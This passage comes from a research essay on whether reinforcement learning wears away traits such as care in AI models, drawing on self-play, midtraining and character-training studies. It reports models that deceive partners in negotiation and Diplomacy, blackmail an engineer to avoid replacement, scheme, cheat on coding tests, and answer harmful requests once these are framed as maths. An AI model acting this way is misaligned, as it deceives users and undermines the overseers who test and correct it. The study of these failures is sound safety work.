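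The algorithm would give the same advantages if four attempts had failed outright and four had passed. Without the division, they would be −0.005 and +0.005. A reward difference of 0.001 would also produce −1 and +1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most versions add to the denominator.

More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the attempts in a group show the trait and each loses the same small amount, the advantages are

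$$A_{\text{trait}}=-\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{no trait}}=+\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

The size of the loss cancels out. When seven of the eight attempts show concern, each of those seven gets an advantage of −0.38, and the one that doesn't gets +2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare lapse in concern.

The magnification is greatest when the attempts' rewards don't differ for any other reason. If half of the attempts fail for other reasons, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a penalty of 0.01 changes the advantage by only about 0.02. All eight attempts pass in about 0.4% of groups when the model's pass rate is 50%, and in about 66% when it is 95%. Hidden penalties may therefore matter little early in training and much more once the model reliably solves most of its tasks, which would be easy to miss in a short experiment.

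The effect requires a reward with a graded part, such as a length penalty, because under a strict pass-or-fail reward a group in which every attempt passes produces no update. The calculation also assumes that concern consistently lowers the reward. If concern prevents mistakes often enough, the reward from extra passes can outweigh the penalty for extra tokens.

Developers can avoid the magnification by leaving out the division, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did for a different reason, to avoid a bias related to task difficulty. This may reduce performance only slightly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports an average score of 42.80 on eight mathematics benchmarks with the division and 42.51 with a variant that omits it. Leaving it out doesn't remove the trait's underlying disadvantage, so a long run with a weak KL penalty or none could still wear the trait down, though more slowly.

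## What happened to human conventions in agents trained by self-play

Game-playing programs that learned almost entirely from reward show most clearly what long training does to an agent when nothing keeps its behaviour close to that of humans. Most of them learned by self-play, in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The copies improve as the agent does, so it can practise for millions of games without a human player.

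Self-play favors a human convention only if the convention raises the score. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, where each can keep left or right, and they crash unless they make the same choice. A population that keeps left scores as well as one that keeps right, so chance determines which one training reaches, and after that no single car gains by switching. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, add that self-play drivers may pass each other much closer than people would find comfortable, because each has trained only with copies of itself.

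*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows the same thing in a tiny card game. One player sees a hand and must signal which one it is by its choice of action. Thirty self-play runs with different random starting points settled on different codes, and players with different codes misread each other.

### Games that need no partner

Playing unlike a human doesn't hurt an agent in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods for such games converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average however the opponent plays, so the agent doesn't need to know what people usually do.

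DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the best-known case. Its network takes in a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the moves the search chose and the actual winner, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

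In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human players, for comparison. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several of the corner sequences that professionals play, and it later came to favour previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners meet early, only much later in training. Reward evidently led AlphaGo Zero to many human ideas that help win games, but it dropped some once it found something better.

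### Strong players that make poor partners

The missing conventions hurt performance when a game requires cooperation. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and score as a team by giving each other hints. Partners can agree that a hint about colour means almost anything, and a newcomer won't understand it.

Researchers test for such private codes by pairing agents from separate training runs, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes as an easier substitute for testing with people. The Other-Play method discourages arbitrary conventions during training, though some still form, such as using every colour hint to request one specific move. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play with a method whose first level uses no conventions. The table shows average scores in three-player Hanabi, where the maximum is 25.

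| Method | With its own training partners | With separately trained agents | With bots that imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Removing the private codes almost closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners but barely helped with the human-like bots, so an agent without private codes can still lack human conventions.

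Researchers found the same problem in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of human play, and the pattern also appeared, less strongly, with real people. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), a person can stall some trained agents just by putting plates on several counters. The agents then stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they can do every step the recipe still needs.

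Agents may not need human data to work well with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents with varied partners in varied kitchens. In a study with 73 participants, these agents worked better with people than agents trained by earlier methods. This supports the earlier suggestion that task variety affects which habits survive, although here variety taught agents to adapt to people rather than to keep habits they already had.

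The largest experiments used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support has to match the attack exactly, so allies need shared expectations. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, it beat top human players with an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where an average player scores 14.3%, the result depended on the company:

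- One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games, scored 11.0%.
- One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.
- One DORA among six copies from a second DORA run scored 7.5%, and 3.2% with the roles reversed.

DORA was therefore a strong player among agents like itself and slightly below average among agents that played like people. The two runs in the last result differed only in their random seed, but they apparently led to incompatible ways of cooperating.

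### Agents that began with human habits

AlphaGo Zero and DORA never had human habits, so neither can show whether reward wears such habits away. Agents that first learned from people are a better comparison.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently. A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it won. When they updated both networks, the language diverged from English. They therefore kept the copy fixed and made one imitation update after every four reward updates. With these precautions, the network's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

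How the agents negotiated changed more than their language. Against the frozen imitator, their average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. With people, it fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because only 67.3% of negotiations ended in a deal, down from 76.5%. Some agents also pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later "concede" it, although the people in the training data had generally been honest. These examples don't measure a fall in honesty, but they show that agents can still use the English they learned from people after losing some of the conduct they learned with it.

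Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured the drift directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then rewarded the first network for how well the second produced the correct German, regardless of what the English looked like. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

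| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network trained, first one frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward on German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward plus a bonus for plausible English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| The same, plus a bonus for matching a picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Most of the improvement in German came from training the second network. Letting the English drift added only about two points, and the English score fell by more than half. In one run the first network wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, and the second network learned to translate it correctly.

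The bonus for plausible English came from a separate language model (the table shows results for the version trained on image captions). It restored the grammar but did not depend on whether a sentence had the right meaning, so a fluent but irrelevant sentence could still score well. The picture bonus helped with meaning. Similarly, training that keeps a model's text plausible could preserve the way a considerate agent talks while the words come to mean something else, as in the AI 2027 scenario. However, both bonuses also improved the German, so keeping human conventions doesn't always lower task performance.

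Cooperation deteriorated in Diplomacy. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then by self-play, with rewards for gaining supply centres and for the final result. After self-play, the share of its support orders that went to other players rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those orders that the supported attack or defence needed to succeed fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Multiplying the two shares shows that effective support for other players fell by roughly a third, from about 0.75% of all support orders to 0.48%. The agent's overall rating hardly changed, so a test of skill would not have revealed this decline.

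Starting from human play wasn't enough to preserve human conventions in later work either. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) tracked how often agents' preferred moves matched those of people. Without a continuing tie to human play, agents matched people less often as training went on, including one that had started as an imitator. This is compatible with the seemingly more reassuring finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point, because they measured forgetting on tasks outside the training, while the Diplomacy researchers measured the behaviour that the reward was changing.

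### Training with a human anchor

The remedy in Diplomacy was to penalise an agent throughout for departing from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first did this in the search an agent runs before each move. They trained a network to imitate people and used it as an anchor. If τ(a) is the probability that the imitator would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected value, then over many rounds of search the agent's policy approaches

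$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the earlier optimum under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. The value depends on what the other players do, so the search has to estimate all players' choices together.

Suppose an imitator of human play considers three moves. The familiar move has an expected score of 0.150, a common mistake has 0.130, and an unusual move has 0.155. At λ = 0.1, the weight of the unusual move relative to the familiar one is (0.05/0.80) × e^(0.005/0.1), or about 0.066. At λ = 0.001 it is (0.05/0.80) × e^5, or about 9.3. The full results are:

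| Move | Imitator | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 82.0% | 9.7% |
| Common mistake | 15% | 12.6% | almost 0% |
| Unusual | 5% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The strong anchor leaves human play almost unchanged, including its mistakes. The weak anchor removes the mistake but also replaces the familiar move for a gain of half a percentage point. But even a weak anchor can preserve a convention, or any other trait, that doesn't affect reward, whereas nothing in pure self-play favors keeping it.

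The experiments support this. At λ = 0.1, the Diplomacy agent of Jacob and colleagues predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without the penalty. DORA, by contrast, predicted only 29.1% of human moves, and an agent that started from human games but trained without the penalty predicted 37.8%.

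Bakhtin and colleagues also used the anchor during self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, draws λ from a range of values when it models the other players, because some people stick to familiar play more than others. It uses a low λ for its own moves. In 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error were too large to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

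Meta's Cicero (2022) extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in English. It combined a language model trained on human conversations with planning anchored to human play. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Meta had tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which it promised to protect a player while arranging an attack with someone else. Human Diplomacy players do this too, and anchoring an agent to human examples preserves whatever behavior those examples contain, including deception.

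An anchor may need very little human data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated drivers by self-play, with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from an imitator built from 30 minutes of human driving. On unfamiliar roads, among recordings of real drivers, agents trained with the penalty had a collision rate of 14.65%, compared with 27.3% for those trained without it. Among copies of themselves, both groups reached their destinations almost equally often, so testing them only with copies would have hidden most of the difference.

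Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated this with about 63 years of simulated driving. Pure self-play agents caused collisions in 2.1% of tests with recorded human drivers. The figure was 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data in the anchor and 0.6% with three hours, though the agents went off the road slightly more often. Recorded drivers can't react to the agent, so real traffic might give different results. The human data was a tiny fraction of the agents' experience. It was probably enough because the agents had already learned to drive from reward, and the data only had to steer them toward one of many workable styles.

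Both driving studies also measure divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty usually applied to language models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

This penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of doing something people do approaches zero. In the usual direction, the divergence can be only ln 20, or about 3, even when an agent completely drops a habit that people show in 95% of cases. The driving version should therefore preserve common habits better. Minimizing it amounts to continuing to imitate the anchor, much like the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues mixed into their negotiation training.

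### Drift in the written reasoning of language models

A language model that reasons before answering is in a similar position to the two translators, because its chain of thought can help it earn reward even when no other reader can understand the text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by outcome-based reinforcement learning straight from a base model, mixed languages within a single chain of thought and produced reasoning that was hard to read. The training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, whereas the bonus for good English in the translation experiment had raised performance.

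Meaning can drift along with form. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "illusions" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret, somewhat like the translators' use of "punk". *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* asks at what point training stops choosing among human-like characters and starts to produce something more alien. R1-Zero suggests there may be no single point, because its language became irregular fairly early in the history of such training, while much of its reasoning still followed steps a person would recognise.

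Self-play has also returned as a way to train language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them, and a program checks the answers. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model by self-play on simple zero-sum games and found that the model's mathematics improved. Both started with models pretrained on human text and mainly measured skill. One version of Absolute Zero, built on a small Llama model, produced a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". A single passage is weak evidence of a change in values, especially since the model could have learned the idea from fiction. But neither method rewards a model for treating people well, and the training tasks involve no people, so a longer run of this kind would be a good test of whether care for people learned in pretraining lasts when training does not reinforce it.

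### Conventions and care

A convention is one of several solutions that would work equally well if everyone adopted it. Losing a convention makes an agent hard to work with, but it doesn't make the agent stop caring about people. Care affects which outcomes an agent is willing to accept, and an agent can follow conventions without caring or care without following them. Cicero followed human conventions well enough to deceive people, while a considerate driver who is used to keeping left may still cause an accident in a country where people keep right.

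AlphaGo Zero and DORA therefore provide little evidence about whether care erodes. They support the narrower claim that training on reward alone produces human ways of acting only if they help earn reward. Unlike a pretrained model, neither agent had a human character that training could reuse.

The translators, negotiators and Diplomacy agents that began by imitating people are more like language models than the other agents are. They became less like people, sometimes for very little reward. But they were small networks trained on narrow human data, and the reward affected almost everything they could do. A large language model has learned about people from a vast range of text, and most of that knowledge never comes up in a coding task. If the comparison holds, any loss of care should appear first in the long tasks on which the model is trained for reward.

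The success of human anchors is encouraging, but an anchor requires examples of the behaviour it is meant to preserve. Thirty minutes of driving contains thousands of decisions about how much room to leave other people. Developers have far fewer records of how a considerate person would manage a week-long software project with hundreds of AI agents, and the behaviour of a model still close to its pretraining is only a guess at what that person would do.

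## Do traits survive further training on unrelated tasks?

Researchers can test for fading in language models more directly than in game-playing agents. They install a trait, train the model on tasks where the trait should make no difference to the reward, and then measure the trait again. The results so far are mixed, and they are hard to interpret because a trait that doesn't show up in the second measurement may have faded, or it may never have generalized to the situations tested.

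### Traits learned from documents about AI

Human writing contains many stories in which AI systems turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most references to AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

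The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, for instance because it avoids a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles and interviews, but not those in the questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

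| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, in which they were trained to imitate conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The installed trait survived, although post-training made the better model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think it got worse because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception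 or power-seeking.

The researchers also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Each model's misalignment rate stayed about the same throughout. Earlier work had suggested that models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining, so the extra training could have undone the effect of post-training. The result is good evidence that a trait can last through a lot of harmless imitation training, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which the study didn't test. The documents gave no protection against harmful training. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on subtly dangerous medical, financial or sports advice.

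### Reasoning training on a larger model

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. It used three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither.

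All three versions then learned to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three versions ended up about equally good at science questions and competitive programming.

On the multiple-choice questions from which Tice and colleagues had generated the documents, the version trained on documents about aligned AIs scored highest and the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored lowest, as expected. All three versions scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the aligned version and the version without documents stayed level or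 fell slightly, while the misaligned version improved and then got worse again.

The differences mostly disappeared in ordinary conversation. OpenAI used seven chat tests, which covered behavior such as obeying its written specification, deceiving users and blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement. The aligned and misaligned versions had similar scores on five. The aligned version did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark that measures sustained concern for human well-being in difficult decisions about health, law, education and other subjects. On every test, both scored at least as well as the version without documents.

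The last set of tests evaluated the models as agents. In some tests, the models could break rules secretly, and others were coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned version had the best scores for not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, but the worst score on a task of checking long documents. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

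OpenAI presents this as an early negative result, in which the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did. The researchers who made the documents are more hopeful. They point out that on questions close to the documents, a difference survived heavy reinforcement learning. Extra documents also helped in chat, especially early in the run, and the aligned version improved on some of the agent tests that the documents had targeted. The researchers built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and they expect better documents to have a larger effect.

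The chat results only weakly support the hopeful reading. Documents about misaligned AIs helped about as much as documents about aligned ones, so the improvement can't come from an aligned character that survived training. Both groups suspect that the documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. The difference that remained on multiple-choice questions is better evidence that traits persist, but only in situations very like those in the documents.

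The agent results aren't clear evidence of erosion either. A model that has only been through pretraining and midtraining can't do most agent tasks, so there is no earlier score to compare with. The documents may never have affected the model's behaviour as an agent.

During reinforcement learning, scores rose on every chat test except blackmail, including the benchmark of concern for human well-being. The reward covered only mathematics, coding and similar tasks, so if unrewarded traits simply faded, these scores should have fallen. This less prominent finding may matter more for the question of care, but it doesn't prove that the models came to care more. They reasoned before answering, and better reasoning may have helped them work out what a good answer would contain or recognise that they were taking a test. There was also only one run of each version, so some of the smaller differences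 could be due to chance.

### Other evidence that traits persist

Anthropic's work on its own models gives a more positive picture of midtraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in tests where an AI could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Few of the documents resembled the tests.

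To test whether alignment gains from earlier training last, researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One was trained only on generic conversations and agent tasks. The other three were also trained on constitutional documents, and two of those were then trained to imitate carefully written answers about harmlessness or Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The advantage from the documents and the carefully written answers persisted throughout the run, and the models' alignment kept improving.

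But the reinforcement learning used tasks that target harmlessness, so δ was probably positive for the measured traits. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when reward is unrelated to them. Kutasov and colleagues also use these runs to argue that training for ability was not the main cause of blackmail by earlier Claude models, but the argument would be stronger if the runs had included such training. Elsewhere they warn that developers now use so much outcome-based reinforcement learning, on such varied tasks, that standard safety data may not generalise as well as it used to.

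A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues is closer to this case. They trained models not to scheme, which includes secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose, and then gave them more reinforcement learning to improve their abilities. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the effect of the anti-scheming training weakened only slightly. This is probably the most direct evidence that a trained trait can survive later training for ability, though a slight loss could become a large one in a much longer run.

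Cho and colleagues' experiments on refusing harmful requests gave similar results on average. Besides counting harmful answers, they had a second model score each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the average score by 0.02, while imitating worked reasoning raised it by 0.83. However, the exception among the larger models also appears in these scores. After mathematics training, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the biggest set of requests rose from 1.09 to 1.35, nearly five standard errors. The researchers also stopped training early, which would limit any slow decline.

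### When the task doesn't reveal the motive

Training can weaken a trait's influence even when the tasks seem neutral toward it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter bases the choice on each crew's skill, recent work and time spent waiting, and never mentions cost. The competing motive is to keep costs as low as possible.

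The researchers first midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it some general instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. These examples showed how to do the task but not why one crew was better than another. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers instead chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The motive from midtraining had therefore survived the later training and determined how the model generalised.

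It was also fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the charter and profit conflicted and profit won. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change lowered the other model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. The altered charter model also began to follow the charter less often when doing so cost more. Yet in conversation it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as much as before, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change.

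The 2% of conflicting examples pushed against the trait, so this training wasn't unrelated to it. But a developer's mix of coding and business tasks could easily, and accidentally, contain that many cases in which the accepted answer ignores a principle the model is supposed to hold.

A second experiment trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model with reinforcement learning, again on tasks where both motives led to the same rewarded answer. After imitation training, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason in writing, the gap was moderate at the start and shrank slightly over 256 steps.

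The charter motive was nominally reward-orthogonal here, because either motive earned full reward, but the two probably weren't equally easy to follow. Finding the cheapest crew mostly means comparing prices, while applying the charter means going through several rules in order. A model that can't write out its reasoning will make more mistakes with the longer procedure, so it would earn more reward with the shorter one. This would be another hidden disadvantage, like the length penalties discussed earlier.

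The model's written reasoning suggests that it still knew the charter. It often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, this behavior resembles Kokotajlo's prediction of a model that still professes a value that no longer affects what it does.

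### Habits that the training never exercises

A trait can also weaken because later training exercises only part of it. Baines and colleagues taught models about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 1,024 examples that used four of the rules. As training continued, the models followed those four more often, but models of every size followed the other four less often.

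Other experiments have produced a similar effect with ordinary instructions, mostly using a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one, each prompt had a tag specifying the language of the answer, and the model initially followed it. The researchers then trained the model only on prompts with the English tag, using answers from another model. Afterwards, it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish, although the training had never penalised following a Spanish tag.

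The effect depended heavily on how varied the requested languages were. The model continued to follow the Spanish tag when the training prompts asked for English, French or German, but not when they asked for English, British English or Scottish English. Adding unrelated examples of following instructions made little difference, even when they were 90% of the data. Reinforcement learning sometimes caused such losses, but less often than training the model to imitate another model did. Larger models were, if anything, more susceptible than smaller ones.

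These results come with several caveats. The researchers didn't choose their test cases at random, some runs used high learning rates, and small changes in wording could reverse the outcome. For example, a model trained to mention elephants could still mention cats on request, but one trained to mention plants would no longer mention animals. Obeying a language tag is also much simpler than caring about people.

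Still, they suggest how care could fade without any pressure against it. Care involves noticing whether an action will hurt someone and behaving differently if it will. In a long run of coding problems where nobody could be hurt, the answer is always no, just as the tag was always English, so a model might gradually stop checking. Including even a small share of tasks in which people's interests vary, and the right action varies with them, could prevent this.

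The study of role-play by Oh and colleagues supports using varied training. Training on school mathematics slightly reduced a model's ability to stay in character, while assigning varied personas during training increased it. Imitation again did more damage than reinforcement learning. Copying written solutions to the same problems lowered the role-play score from 3.19 to 2.53, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.06.

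The loss from reinforcement learning may have been small because the model could already solve 83.5% of the problems, so most of its styles probably had high pass rates and filtering out failures would have removed little. On harder tasks, where a few styles succeed and most fail, the same filtering would remove much more.

### Distance, depth and length

Some traits last and others don't. This could depend on how much the test differs from the data that installed the trait, how deeply the trait was installed, or how long the later training goes on.

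Distance is the explanation with the clearest support. In OpenAI's study, the documents had the largest effect on the questions they were based on, a smaller effect on the textbook questions, and mostly no effect in chat and agent tasks. But surface similarity can't be the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misconduct in agent tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The advice probably carried over so well because it included reasons for acting one way rather than another, which can apply in many settings. However, they measured this before any long reinforcement learning, so the result shows that a trait can carry over to very different tasks but doesn't show that it would survive such training.

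Depth is harder to define, but if it means the amount of text used to install a trait, it doesn't seem to matter much. Tice and colleagues got a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training when they spread the aligned documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they used about a tenth as many in the last 1%. In the trading experiments, changing a small part of the later examples affected behaviour more than greatly changing the amount of midtraining.

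Depth could instead mean how well a trait connects to the rest of what a model knows and values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that these connections affect generalisation. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

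In agent tests, training on documents that explained the values behind a set of rules also made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for harm. The rate fell from 20% to 2% in one Qwen model and from 6% to zero in another. Li and colleagues didn't follow this training with reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether a trait lasts longer when the training explains the reasons for it.

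There is little evidence on how the length of later training affects traits. When Li and colleagues increased the later fine-tuning from 1,250 examples to 80,000, the benefit of the documents disappeared in one comparison because the models without the documents had caught up and almost stopped misbehaving, not because anything had eroded. The content of the later training seems to matter more than the amount, since 728 million tokens of harmless text changed little in one study and 164 conflicting examples reversed a preference in another.

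That comparison may be misleading for very long runs. Suppose each step of reinforcement learning lowers the log-odds of a trait by 0.001. After 256 steps, a trait that began at 95% would be at 93.6%, a change that would be hard to detect in most of these experiments. After 3,000 steps, it would be at about 49%. A short experiment can therefore rule out rapid fading, but it can't distinguish a stable trait from one that is slowly disappearing.

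Nearly all these experiments also measure traits that researchers trained into the model. Researchers have tracked compassion through later helpfulness and coding training as well, but there is very little work on care that models inherit from pretraining.

The version of OpenAI's model that read no extra documents comes closest to testing this. It had no safety training, so any concern for people it showed came mainly from pretraining, and perhaps partly from the examples it imitated while learning to reason. Its scores on most chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that concern learned in pretraining fades quickly when later training doesn't reinforce it, at least in conversation. Its scores on agent tests did not rise consistently, and long agent tasks are where concern should weaken first according to the argument for erosion.

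## What happens when reward pays for breaking a trait

In most of the experiments so far, a trait made little or no difference to reward. When breaking the trait raises the reward, the δ/β formula predicts that the trait will weaken, however carefully developers instilled it. Recent results mostly match this prediction. They also show that a rule can still appear in a model's reasoning after it has stopped restraining the model's actions.

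### Rewarding a model for ignoring its constitution

Khursheed and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six named cheeses to six others. The original model doesn't have the last two preferences, so they make it easy to see how well the training worked. The researchers trained the model on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution and taught it to imitate about 5,100 worked answers. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed the rules.

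The researchers next rewarded these character-trained models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems, with variables and constraints, and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain words. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form.

| Model and reward | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
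| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution still rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution helped more. It held the average rate to 65% after 120 steps, though this was still well above the rate at step 60.

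The delay may have come from a lower starting point rather than resistance. In natural log-odds, the original model moved by about 3.9 in the first 60 steps, while the character-trained models moved by at least 4.7. Under the δ/β formula, a given reward shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point, so a model that starts lower takes longer to reach a given rate. The comparison is rough because these rates count requests rather than single attempts. Another result also supports this explanation. A model given the same character training without the rule against harm started just as low and reached 59% after 60 steps, so the rule itself doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

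The researchers also rewarded cheating on programming tasks. They then gave the models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. One character-trained model reached 52% and another 13%, but repeat runs varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

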